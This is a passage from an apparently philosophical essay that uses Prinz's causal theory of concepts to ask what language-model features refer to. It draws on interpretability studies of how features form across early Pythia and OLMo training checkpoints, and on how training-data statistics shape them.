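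Prinz's two conditions imply that Swampman's concept refers to nothing at first, because nothing has yet caused a tokening of it. The concept still has the same cognitive content as Davidson's, since the same appearances would activate it. If the first tokening is enough to supply an incipient cause, the concept starts to refer to monarchs when he first sees one, or to viceroys if he sees a viceroy first.

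Anyone who thinks that Swampman can think about monarchs from the moment he appears will find this hard to accept. The objection has some force because he behaves exactly as Davidson would. We have much less reason to object in the case of an untrained language model, since its predictions are close to random guesses and its features do nothing useful.

A closer counterpart to Swampman would be a model whose random starting weights happened to match those of the finished Pythia. It would predict text just as well, and a sparse autoencoder would find the same features in it, but no text would have helped form them. On Prinz's theory, a feature of this model would refer to nothing until some text activated it, even if the matching feature in Pythia referred to dogs. An ordinary copy of Pythia's weights doesn't raise this problem, because the text that formed the original features is also part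 of the copy's history.

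## What do features respond to at the earliest checkpoints?

The inputs that activate a feature soon after it forms are a clue to its incipient cause. If a feature in a finished model were active on text about women, but its early version had been active on the letters "woman" wherever they occurred, the string would be a better candidate for the incipient cause than women themselves. Most studies of early checkpoints find features for single words and word fragments before features for broader groups of words. They also find exceptions, and the way they choose and label features probably makes the pattern look neater than it is.

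### Measuring a feature's effect at each checkpoint

The most detailed evidence comes from *Crosscoding Through Time*, in which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion weights each. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on each model's middle layer, using two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints around the points where the model's grammar or activations changed most. For Pythia, the paper gives these as 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at about 2 million tokens per step.

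Between steps 64 and 2,000, Pythia went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects. To find the features responsible, Bayazit and colleagues used a grammar test called BLiMP. One item begins "The octopi", and a model passes if it gives "have" a higher probability than "has". For each text x, they calculated

m(x) = log p(wrong word | x) − log p(correct word | x)

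so a lower m means a better answer. A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when they set the feature's strength to zero:

IE = m(x without the feature) − m(x)

Suppose that at step 512 a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" a probability of 0.2, so that m is −1.10. Without the feature, it gives each word 0.4, so m is 0 and the indirect effect is 1.10. Suppose also that the same feature has an indirect effect of 0.66 at step 2,000 and 0.44 at step 143,000. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

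RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints)

The total here is 2.20, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated these effects from gradients, which is much faster than removing thousands of features one at a time. To check the estimates, they individually removed the ten most important features for each part of the test and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the relative damage, compared with 0.79 for a measure using only decoder norms.

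The formula ignores signs, so a feature that made the model's answers worse counts as much as one that improved them. It also compares each feature only with itself, so a feature with a tiny effect at step 512 and none later would score 1 for step 512.

### From "-ans" to named entities

Bayazit and colleagues labelled the most important features by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. These are some of their results for Pythia:

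| What the feature is active on | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The string "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Names and titles of several words, such as "Buick Lesabre" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
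| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

It makes sense that fragments would help with agreement. To choose between "has" and "have" after "vans", a model only needs to detect that the word is plural, and words ending in "-ans" or "-ists" usually are.

The clearest evidence that an early feature can respond to letters rather than a word is a feature for words beginning with "man". Bayazit and colleagues found it in a separate comparison of steps 512 and 2,000. It made the continuations "-hood", "-ned" and "-hattan" more likely, and it mattered about nine times as much at step 512 as at step 2,000. Under Prinz's rule for borrowed concepts, this feature couldn't simply take on the content of the word "man", because that word doesn't occur in "Manhattan".

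The "woman" feature looks more like a feature for a noun, but English spelling may explain the difference. Few words unrelated to women begin with "woman", so a detector for the string and a detector for the noun would behave the same on nearly all text.

In a comparison of steps 64 and 512, the features that mattered more at step 64 include ones for the endings "-ese" and "-ara", while features for "analysis", "people" and "men" mattered about equally at both steps. The features for "-ans" and "-ists" mattered at least ten times as much at step 512 as at step 64. They seem to have gained their influence somewhat before step 1,000, when Ge and colleagues saw most new features begin to form. The results for step 64 deserve less weight because the model was still guessing, so a feature's indirect effect at that point shows only how it shifted a guess.

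The full lists also contain broad features that matter early and simple ones that matter late. One Pythia feature, for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people, had almost all its effect at step 512 and almost none at step 2,000. Another, for plural nouns naming artistic professions, mattered about equally at both steps. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs had its whole effect at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, while the similar Pythia feature mattered most at the end. BLOOM already had a feature for French nouns about government and administration at 550 million tokens. Two of the features that mattered most at the end of Pythia's training respond to line breaks.

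### What a grammar test can find

These lists include only features that are active on the test's sentences and affect the choice of verb. A feature for text about dogs might form early and be very active, but it would probably have little effect on whether a verb is singular or plural. The lists therefore can't show whether such a feature starts out responding to one word.

The test's vocabulary also affects which features appear. One of the four parts of BLiMP that Bayazit and colleagues used concerns irregular plurals, which probably helps explain why "man", "men", "woman", "people" and "analysis" all appear. Bayazit and colleagues similarly suggest that a feature for words meaning "boss" ranked highly in BLOOM probably because that noun was common in the test sentences.

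Some of a model's broad features may also form earlier than its predictions suggest. *Learning to Read Out* shows that the weights that turn a model's last activations into predictions can lag behind the activations. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Combining the same activations with the output weights from the end of training produced "are". In Pythia-6.9B, a simple classifier could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance.

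The indirect effect depends on the probabilities a model gives to words, so this delay affects it too. A feature for plural nouns in general could exist at step 512 and have almost no measurable effect until the output weights learned to use it. The delay might affect features for particular endings less if the output weights learned to use those first, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of feature.

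### Words for animals by step 1,000

The output weights show some early grouping by meaning. Each token has its own row of these weights, which the model uses to calculate how likely that token is to come next. *Learning to Read Out* tests whether a classifier can use a word's row to predict its category in WordNet, a database that sorts words into broad classes such as nouns for animals.

In Pythia-160M, the typical classifier's accuracy rose from 0.50 (chance) at step 0 to 0.87 at the end of training. By step 1,000, classifiers could recognise all 35 categories tested, and for 33 of them the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000. Word frequency and length don't explain this, because from step 512 onwards, classifiers that used only such information did worse than those that used the rows.

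Words for animals have more in common than words ending in "-ans", so this is evidence against the simple view that models learn strings first and meanings much later. However, the researchers supplied the categories. A classifier can combine many small differences between rows, and its success doesn't show that the model has one feature for animals or uses the grouping in its predictions.

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. To study forms, they compared the probabilities of paired sentences such as "I love books." and "I love book." The correct forms began to gain probability by about 100 million tokens (roughly step 50) and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens (roughly steps 500 to 5,000).

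To study meanings, they measured how closely the direction of a word's embedding, its list of numbers inside the model, matched its final direction. The match began to improve well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion, or about step 48,000. But this measures when directions settle, and a direction can keep changing long after a feature's firing profile has stabilised. The WordNet categories suggest that Pythia groups words by meaning much earlier than step 48,000. The apparent gap between form and meaning may therefore be largely due to measuring them differently.

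### When features for academic subjects appear

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for much broader features, such as ones for chemistry or law. They gave the 12-billion-weight Pythia model about 26,000 exam questions and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 512 features to its activations at the final checkpoint. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers matched the best labels to nine subjects. They then applied the same autoencoder to 24 earlier checkpoints.

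During the first 1,000 steps, fewer than 3% of these labelled features were active. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000, fell by 32 points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. It passed 99% by the end. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were somewhat active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first group appeared early because numbers, symbols and formal language are common in the training text.

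These dates are probably too late for many of the features, because the autoencoder could detect only the directions that the model used at the end of training. The temporary fall of 32 points fits this explanation. It seems more likely that directions were shifting than that the model lost a third of its academic subjects and then relearned them. Sawmya and colleagues also mention reorganisation as a possible cause.

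The activity in the first few steps is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder always selects exactly one feature per question, so even an untrained model will activate a feature. Some features also count towards more than one subject, such as the one labelled "Mathematical Problem Solving", which counts towards both mathematics and physics. If the untrained model happened to activate this feature, both subjects would seem to have appeared at the start.

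### A feature for "firm"

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* uses a different method, which allows a feature's direction and firing profile to change. Xu and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of a series of checkpoints, starting each one from the weights of the previous one. Features with the same number in consecutive autoencoders are therefore likely to correspond.

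One study distinguishes token-level features, which are active mainly on one token, from concept-level features, which are active on several related tokens. For example, "Authentication" and "getRole()" might both activate a feature for user authentication. The study followed 256 randomly chosen features through the training of Pythia-410M and describes three patterns. Some features responded to the same token throughout. Some shifted from one token to another, or to a broader concept. Others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a token or a concept.

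At step 0, one feature was active on "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm and cherish" and "landscape design firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still included "a firm mattress". By the end, they were all about companies, such as "prestigious law firm". This comes closer than anything in the Bayazit study to showing one feature move from responding to a string towards responding to a kind of thing, a change that a crosscoder with a fixed firing profile can't show directly. But every final example listed contains the word "firm". The feature learned to separate two senses of the word, but the examples don't show that it would respond to a company described in other words.

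Xu and colleagues also devised a numerical measure of how well formed a feature is. For each feature, they took the 25 places in the text where it was most active at the end of training, and compared the model's activations at those same places at earlier steps:

progress = average similarity among the 25 places − average similarity among random places

Token-level features typically scored highly from step 0, while concept-level features started lower and rose gradually. The high early scores are unsurprising, because even an untrained model receives every occurrence of a token as the same list of numbers. The gradual rise is more informative, because nothing in an untrained model makes "authentication" resemble "getRole()". The same rise appeared when Xu and colleagues trained the autoencoders in reverse order, starting from the final checkpoint.

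They warn, however, that some early features can't be tracked reliably. Features can merge during training, and an autoencoder may learn a different set of features even when the activations haven't changed. The "firm" feature might therefore be two features that had the same index at different times.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) report noisier features at the start of training. They fitted separate autoencoders to six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion weights, and sorted 100 features from each by hand. At step 100, one feature was active on "Earl", on the "b" in "Scarborough" and on "pollution". By step 10,000 there were features for single words, such as "known" in "also known as". At the end there were features for passages that define a term or describe the properties of a substance. Features that they couldn't interpret became steadily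 rarer during training. Features for single tokens became more common until the middle of training, and broader features became more common after that.

Both studies find that broader features increase later in training, but they disagree about whether features for single tokens are present at the start. The choice of layer may matter, since Xu and colleagues looked mainly at layer 4 and Inaba and colleagues at layer 12. The choice of training steps may also matter, since Ge and colleagues saw the features of untrained Pythia models weaken suddenly around step 128, and the first two checkpoints in the Inaba study are steps 10 and 100. But the two studies also used different models, so both explanations are only possibilities.

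### How reliable are the labels?

Nearly all of these findings depend on someone reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describing what they have in common. The description can be too narrow, because a feature most active on "-ans" might also respond weakly to other plural endings, which wouldn't appear among its strongest examples. It can also be too broad, because a feature labelled "plural nouns for people" might respond to only a few dozen words. Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features themselves and accept that this is partly subjective. But the person labelling a feature couldn't see its relative indirect effects, so they are less likely to have described early features as simple because they expected them to be.

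Sawmya and colleagues gave their labels a fairly easy test. The language model wrote each label from ten examples, then used it to judge which of ten more texts had activated the feature. Five of them had, and a label passed if the model identified all five and wrongly included at most one other. "Human-related Processes" and "Natural Phenomena and Processes" both passed, although either could describe a wide range of exam questions.

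A label can also be accurate without showing that the model has learned anything, as Heap and colleagues found with random versions of Pythia. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that labels for a randomly initialised GPT-2 could also score highly, even though repeated runs of the autoencoder didn't reproduce the same features. This is a particular concern at steps 10 to 100, when a model's weights are still close to random.

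Repeated autoencoder runs can find different features in trained models too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. A list of the ten most important features at step 512 might look rather different if the autoencoder were trained again.

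It is also hard to tell how well a crosscoder describes a very early checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's copies and measured how much the loss rose. It rose by 0.00 at step 64, by at most 0.07 at step 512 and by about 0.5 at the end of training. At step 64 the model still predicts so badly that even a poor copy of its activations could raise the loss only a little, so the result there is weak evidence that the earliest checkpoints are the easiest to describe.

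Even an accurate copy of a model's activations may include a lot that the model doesn't use. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) used other methods to break the activations of seven models into components. In a typical case, they needed about 73% of the components to copy the activations but only 7% to keep the model's predictions almost unchanged. Autoencoders learn to copy activations, so many of their features may have little influence. This favours the approach of Bayazit and colleagues, who measured influence directly. Despite their paper's title, Bernas and colleagues don't estimate when any concept first becomes sufficient or follow individual concepts between checkpoints.

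### How many early features respond to a single token?

None of these studies measures what share of all early features respond to a single token. In the three-checkpoint comparison of Pythia, seven of the most important features had at least 30% of their effect at step 512. Five are labeled as responding to one string: "-ans", "-ists", "man", "woman" and the line break. The other two respond to broader groups of nouns. But these seven were chosen from a crosscoder's 16,384 features using a grammar test.

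Inaba and colleagues sorted samples without relying on a grammar test, and many of their earliest features showed no clear pattern. If that is typical, features may usually start as noise, and their first few tokenings would be a poor guide to what they are about.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples. The entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token. Measuring this for every feature at steps 64, 512 and 2,000 could help to settle the question, because it would give an estimate of the missing share without relying on labels. It still wouldn't distinguish a feature for animals from one for a group of words that happen to occur in similar sentences.

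## What in the training data makes a feature form?

The text that activates a feature may differ from the text that produced it. If a feature is active only on the word "dog" at step 512, sentences containing "dog" probably helped to form it, and text about cats may have too. To find out, researchers have to trace the feature back to the training text, or change that text and see how the feature is affected. Results from both methods suggest that features come from patterns across thousands of texts, so it is hard to identify a feature's first cause.

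### Each update combines a thousand texts

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. In its simplest form, one step of gradient descent is

θ_new = θ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ

The sum covers the B texts in the batch. ℓᵢ is the model's loss on text i, and ∇ℓᵢ lists, for each weight, how much that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. η sets the step size. For Pythia, B is 1,024, and each text is 2,048 tokens long.

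Now let φ measure how well formed some feature is, for example by how strongly it responds to text about dogs. For a small step, φ changes by about

Δφ ≈ −(η/B) Σ ∇φ · ∇ℓᵢ

Each text adds a term to this sum. The term is positive if better predictions on that text strengthen the feature, negative if they weaken it, and near zero if the two are unrelated. In a batch of four texts, the contributions might be 5, 3, −2 and 0, so the feature gains 6. Neither of the first two texts strengthened the feature before the other, because the training program adds up all the contributions before it changes any weight.

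By step 1,000, Pythia has processed about a million texts. The effect of each text depends on the ones before it. A text about dogs at step 900, for example, changes weights that every earlier batch helped to set.

Neither the first text with a positive contribution nor the text that takes φ past the level at which we say the feature exists has the role that the monarch in the garden had for John's concept. The first might be a recipe that strengthens the future dog feature slightly by chance when the weights are random. The second may have contributed no more than thousands of others, and if we set the level slightly differently, we would pick out a different text.

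### Concepts with several first causes

On page 255 of *Furnishing the Mind*, Prinz grants that one person can form a concept from several kinds of thing. A first cause could then be a group of encounters or, for a feature, a long series of training batches.

This would also help with Artiga's example of a person who applies one concept to two kinds of tree. If both kinds helped to form the concept, Prinz can agree that it refers to both, and its content no longer depends on which kind happened to come first.

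Counting two actual causes is also better than treating the first cause as a single "tree of kind A or kind B". Artiga considers the single disjunctive cause ad hoc because each kind is a more natural category than the disjunction. Counting two actual causes still excludes Twin Earth's XYZ from our concept of water, because XYZ was never among the causes.

But Prinz would then need to say how much an encounter has to contribute to a concept's formation to count. Suppose John's concept took a week to form and a viceroy flew past on the sixth day. If the viceroy counts, John's concept covers both species, and he makes no mistake when he later applies it to a viceroy. For a feature, we could in principle calculate each text's contribution, but there would be no obvious threshold for which texts count.

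### Changing the number of mentions

Experiments on training data can show which patterns matter. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and tested them on sentences such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is". Each model had 163 million weights and was trained on about 1 billion tokens twice, in 7,560 steps. Most or all of these tokens were ordinary text, and any remainder consisted of correct comparisons in the same format as the test.

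Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but the ordinary text that Chan and colleagues drew on mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. When asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model will answer "France" if it picks the more familiar name or always picks the first one, and "Brazil" only if it compares their areas.

To see which strategy a model was using at each checkpoint, they fitted a formula to its choices:

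p(first country) = σ(a + b log(mentions₁/mentions₂) + c log(area₁/area₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The mentions are those in the text the model had processed so far. The constant a captures a preference for the first or last name, because the test presents every pair in both orders. If b were 1 and a and c were 0, the formula would give "France" a probability of 0.76. If c were 1 and a and b were 0, it would give 0.06. Chan and colleagues then left out each term in turn and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

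The models went through up to three phases, depending on how much of their training text consisted of comparisons:

| Share of comparisons in the training text | First phase | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | More familiar name | A fixed position, until the end of training |
| 0.01% | More familiar name | A fixed position, until the end of training |
| 0.1% | More familiar name | A fixed position, then the right answer from about step 2,500 |
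| 1% | More familiar name | The right answer, within the first 1,000 steps |

The preference for familiar names was almost the same in all four cases. It was strongest at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The true peak may have come before step 200, since that was the first checkpoint they tested. In another run with 1% comparisons, they withheld a fifth of the country pairs from training. The model came to rely on area for these pairs about as much as for the others, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

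Chan and colleagues then changed how often each country appeared. In their sample of ordinary text, the most common country had 165,998 mentions and the least common had 26. When they selected text so that nearly every country had about 10,000 mentions, the early preference became much weaker. When they also evened out the comparison sentences, it almost disappeared, and the models learned to give the right answer sooner. The results were similar for countries' GDP. In a task about people's birth years, the early preference depended more on the comparison sentences, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions many of those people.

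This is good evidence that unequal mentions produce the early preference, since Chan and colleagues changed the mentions directly. The main weakness is that they couldn't do so without changing what the text was about. As they point out, evening out the mentions of countries could mean dropping text about American politics and adding text about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

Chan and colleagues found the same order in OLMo-2, a family of models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights trained on ordinary text. After 9 billion tokens, the number of mentions best predicted the largest model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. On country area, only the two largest models came to rely on the true values. The researchers didn't alter the training data at this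 scale, so the OLMo-2 results support the order of the phases more than they support the explanation.

All of this concerns models' answers, not their features. A model could favor familiar names without a feature for familiarity if it simply gives common tokens a higher probability, as models do when they first fit token frequencies. Chan and colleagues leave open whether anything inside the models tracks how often a name occurs.

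If there were such a feature, it would also carry some information about the world. Across 215 countries and territories, mentions correlate with area at 0.62 (with both on a logarithmic scale), presumably because people write more about large countries. Someone who tested the feature only on ordinary questions might therefore conclude that it tracked size. In the experiments, however, models early in training follow mentions even when this gives the wrong answer, and the preference weakens when mentions become equal, although the countries still differ in size as much as before. Mentions are therefore the immediate cause, and a country's size is an earlier cause that affects how often people mention it.

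### Which patterns form first?

We can follow the whole process from text to internal direction in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a single list of numbers, its embedding, and adjusts these lists so that words that often occur near each other have similar ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a slightly simplified version. They showed that everything it learns depends on one matrix, M, with an entry for each pair of words:

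Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the two occurred independently. An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do more often. It lies between −2 and 2.

If the embeddings start out very small, the model learns M one pattern at a time. The patterns are the eigenvectors of M, which are lists of numbers that M multiplies by a constant without otherwise changing them. The constant, called the eigenvalue and written λ, measures how strong the pattern is in the text. Its strength in the embeddings follows an S-shaped curve from a small starting value, s₀², up to λ. It gets about halfway after a time

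τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s₀²)

so stronger patterns form sooner.

Consider a vocabulary of four words, and suppose that each entry of M is a quarter of the number in this table:

| | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **cat** | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **car** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| **bus** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The table has four patterns. You can check the second by multiplying the numbers in the "dog" row by 1, 1, −1 and −1 and adding the results: 4 + 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. The times below assume s₀² = 0.001 and are in arbitrary units.

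| Pattern | dog, cat, car, bus | Eigenvalue of the table | Eigenvalue of M (λ) | Time to form (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four words share | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1.75 | 4.3 |
| Animals versus vehicles | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 5 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| Dog versus cat | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| Car versus bus | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 12.4 |

When the animal–vehicle pattern is half formed, the dog–cat pattern has reached only about 3% of its final strength. The model can already tell dogs from cars, but it still treats "dog" and "cat" as nearly interchangeable.

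In this example, text about cats contributes as much as text about dogs to forming the direction that first distinguishes "dog" from "car". The direction is like the concept of Artiga's tree observer, except that luck plays no part, because it doesn't matter which animal appears first.

The order in which patterns form also depends on which words people rarely write together. If animal words and vehicle words occurred together less often than chance predicts, so that each 0.5 in the table became −0.5, the first two eigenvalues would change places and the animal–vehicle pattern would form first. This pattern therefore forms partly because sentences like "The dog got on the bus" are rare. That rarity isn't a first cause in Prinz's sense, because his first causes are things that a person encounters.

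When Karkada and colleagues trained their model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its first three patterns corresponded to people's names, government and geography, but the hundredth had no clear theme. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) supports the assumption behind the four-word example. It reports that words occur together less often the further apart they are in a taxonomy, and that the weaker patterns add finer distinctions.

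The word2vec theory describes which similarities between words a model learns first. It fits the finding that Pythia's output weights already group words for animals together by step 1,000. It is also compatible with the evidence from early checkpoints, where features for single words and fragments tend to come before features for broader groups. Even an untrained language model can have a feature for the token "dog", so a model can have such features before it has learned any similarities between words.

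Word2vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model's activations also depend on context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to a simplified next-token predictor. In that model, the order in which patterns form depends on the loss function as well as the text. Strong and weak patterns form together under one way of weighting the errors.

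### Deleting the obvious causes

Language models often arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. The obvious explanation is that people mention neighbouring months together, as in "from December to January". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) confirmed that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and proved that this pattern is enough to produce a circle in word-embedding models.

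They then removed the obvious explanation. Their matrix for English Wikipedia covered 25,000 words, and they erased all 144 entries that paired one month with another. The embeddings still formed a circle with the months in the right order. (They left out May, presumably because "may" is also a common verb.)

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues model this by supposing that each word i is most common at some time of year, tᵢ:

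P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is highest when t equals tᵢ and falls as the two move apart, so words with similar peaks occur together more often than chance predicts. The yearly pattern gets stronger with more seasonal words, so erasing a fixed number of entries matters less as the vocabulary grows.

The circle of months doesn't depend on texts that mention two months together. The time of year is a better candidate for its cause, because it explains why so many otherwise unrelated words follow the same pattern. This is one of the better reasons to look beyond the text for a feature's origin. Dretske makes a similar point about the kangaroo rat: the different signs by which it detects a rattlesnake have little in common except that a snake produces them.

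But the mathematics only requires that something makes the words vary together, which needn't be the seasons themselves. December goes with skiing in text by people who live in, or write about, the colder parts of the northern hemisphere, though in Australia it is a month for the beach. The circle in English Wikipedia therefore comes from how its writers describe the seasons.

### How many mentions does it take?

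In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often related names occur together before a model represents their relation in a simple way. For musicians and their instruments, for example, they asked whether a single linear map (multiplying by a matrix and adding constants) could turn a model's activations for "Miles Davis" into its activations for "trumpet", and also work for other musicians and their instruments. They also tested whether they could use the map to edit the activations for "Miles Davis" so that the model would output "guitar" as his instrument.

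The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names had occurred in the same training sequence. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the maps were nearly perfect once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-weight OLMo model. It didn't seem to matter whether a model reached its number early or late in training.

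A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The edits worked 44% of the time for these pairs, although the model gave the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples. A model can therefore give the right answer without representing the fact in this way.

Merullo and colleagues didn't change the training text, so other differences between common and rare relations might explain part of the correlation. They also studied maps for relations, which are not features in the sense of directions. But if features have similar thresholds, the first relevant text matters no more than the five-hundredth, because without the first, the model would only reach the threshold one mention later.

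*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a component of a trained model, such as a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature, and estimates how much each training sample influenced it. The researchers tested their estimates by removing or adding samples during pretraining.

This is the closest anyone has come to a method for finding a feature's causes, but it ranks texts by influence, and the most influential text may come long after the first one to affect the feature. The ranking also doesn't show which properties of a text mattered. A story about a spaniel might strengthen a dog feature because it is about a dog, or because it contains words like "barked" and "leash". Researchers could test this by adding versions of the story without those words to the training data.

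### Does it matter which text comes first?

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty training runs, ten for each of five sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run of a given size had different starting weights and different batches of text.

The runs developed in much the same way. Simple classifiers began to detect information about grammar and meaning in the activations around step 1,000, and for most tasks they stopped improving around step 10,000. Only two runs, both of the largest model, became severely unstable, with sudden jumps in their loss.

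The finished models agreed less about individual answers. On multiple-choice questions, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If chance alone would make two models agree on 25% of questions, a score of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Van der Wal and colleagues varied the starting weights and the batches together, so we can't tell which caused the differences.

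Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested order more directly by training Pythia models on one fixed set of samples, either shuffled or sorted by a score, such as how common the words were or how early in life people learn them. They tracked 14 statistics of the weights and found the same sequence of training phases in every order, although the phases differed in length. Order still affected performance. Sorting samples from the least to the most varied verbs helped some small models, and reversing that order removed much of the benefit.

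Neither Ge and colleagues nor Stecher and colleagues follow individual features. Their comparisons of models with different starting weights cover when features form and how many last, so they don't show that the same features formed in each model.

Even if similar features form whichever text comes first, this wouldn't refute Prinz, because his condition concerns what actually started a concept, not what had to start it. If two training runs begin with different sentences about dogs, that doesn't change the content of their dog features, just as seeing a different monarch wouldn't have changed the content of John's concept.

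History matters when two different kinds could have started the same feature. Suppose 70% of the texts that help form a feature are about one kind and 30% are about a look-alike. If the first cause were a single text chosen at random, the feature would have a 30% chance of referring to the look-alike. Artiga finds this kind of luck implausible. If the first cause is a group of 1,000 random texts, the look-alike's share will usually be between 27% and 33%, so luck makes little difference.

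But the first cause then hardly differs from the usual cause, because the early texts contain the same mixture as the rest of the training text. Prinz could no longer use the first cause to exclude the look-alike. He would have to accept that the feature refers to both kinds, or find another reason to prefer the more common one. The first cause would still exclude things that were not in the training text. If a company launches a phone called the Monarch after training ends, text about the phone may activate a feature for monarch butterflies, but the phone had no part in forming that feature.

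The first cause would matter more if the training text were sorted. When Elgaar and Amiri sorted samples by word frequency, text from the programming sites GitHub and StackExchange tended to come early and general web pages late. A feature for the word "bug" might then form from reports of software faults and only later become active on text about insects. In a shuffled run, both kinds of text would help to form it. On Prinz's theory, the feature from the sorted run would be about software faults alone, even if the two features ended up with the same firing profile.

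## Do features covary with kinds in the world or only with words?

Prinz's other condition, covariance, requires things of a kind to activate the concept reliably. The string "dog" clearly activates a dog feature reliably. It is less clear whether dogs do, because a model trained only on text gets no sensory input from them.

### From a dog to a feature

A dog can activate a feature in a language model only if someone writes about the dog. Suppose a hiker sees a dog by the river and types "There was a dog by the river" into a chat with the model. The dog feature becomes active when the model processes the sentence.

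At dusk the hiker sometimes confuses dogs with foxes. Suppose he writes "dog" for 90% of the dogs he sees and 10% of the foxes, and "fox" for the rest. The feature is active on 98% of his sentences containing "dog" and 1% of those containing "fox". The chance that an animal he sees will activate it is then:

P(active | dog) = 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.88

P(active | fox) = 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11

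So the feature covaries with dogs, at least among the animals he writes about. But if we already know that he wrote "dog", the chance is 98% whichever animal he saw. Once the text is given, the world makes no further difference:

P(feature | text, world) = P(feature | text)

In philosophers' terms, the text screens off the world from the feature. It does so during training too. The model's weights depend on the training text, the starting weights and the training procedure, so a change in the facts about dogs would not alter the feature unless it altered one of these.

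This screening off is the chain problem stated in terms of probabilities, and it doesn't show that the feature can only be about text. The retina screens off the world in the same way. Given the images on John's retinas and the state of his brain, it makes no further difference to his monarch concept whether a monarch or a perfect puppet produced the images. If screening off prevented a feature from being about dogs, it would also prevent John from thinking about butterflies.

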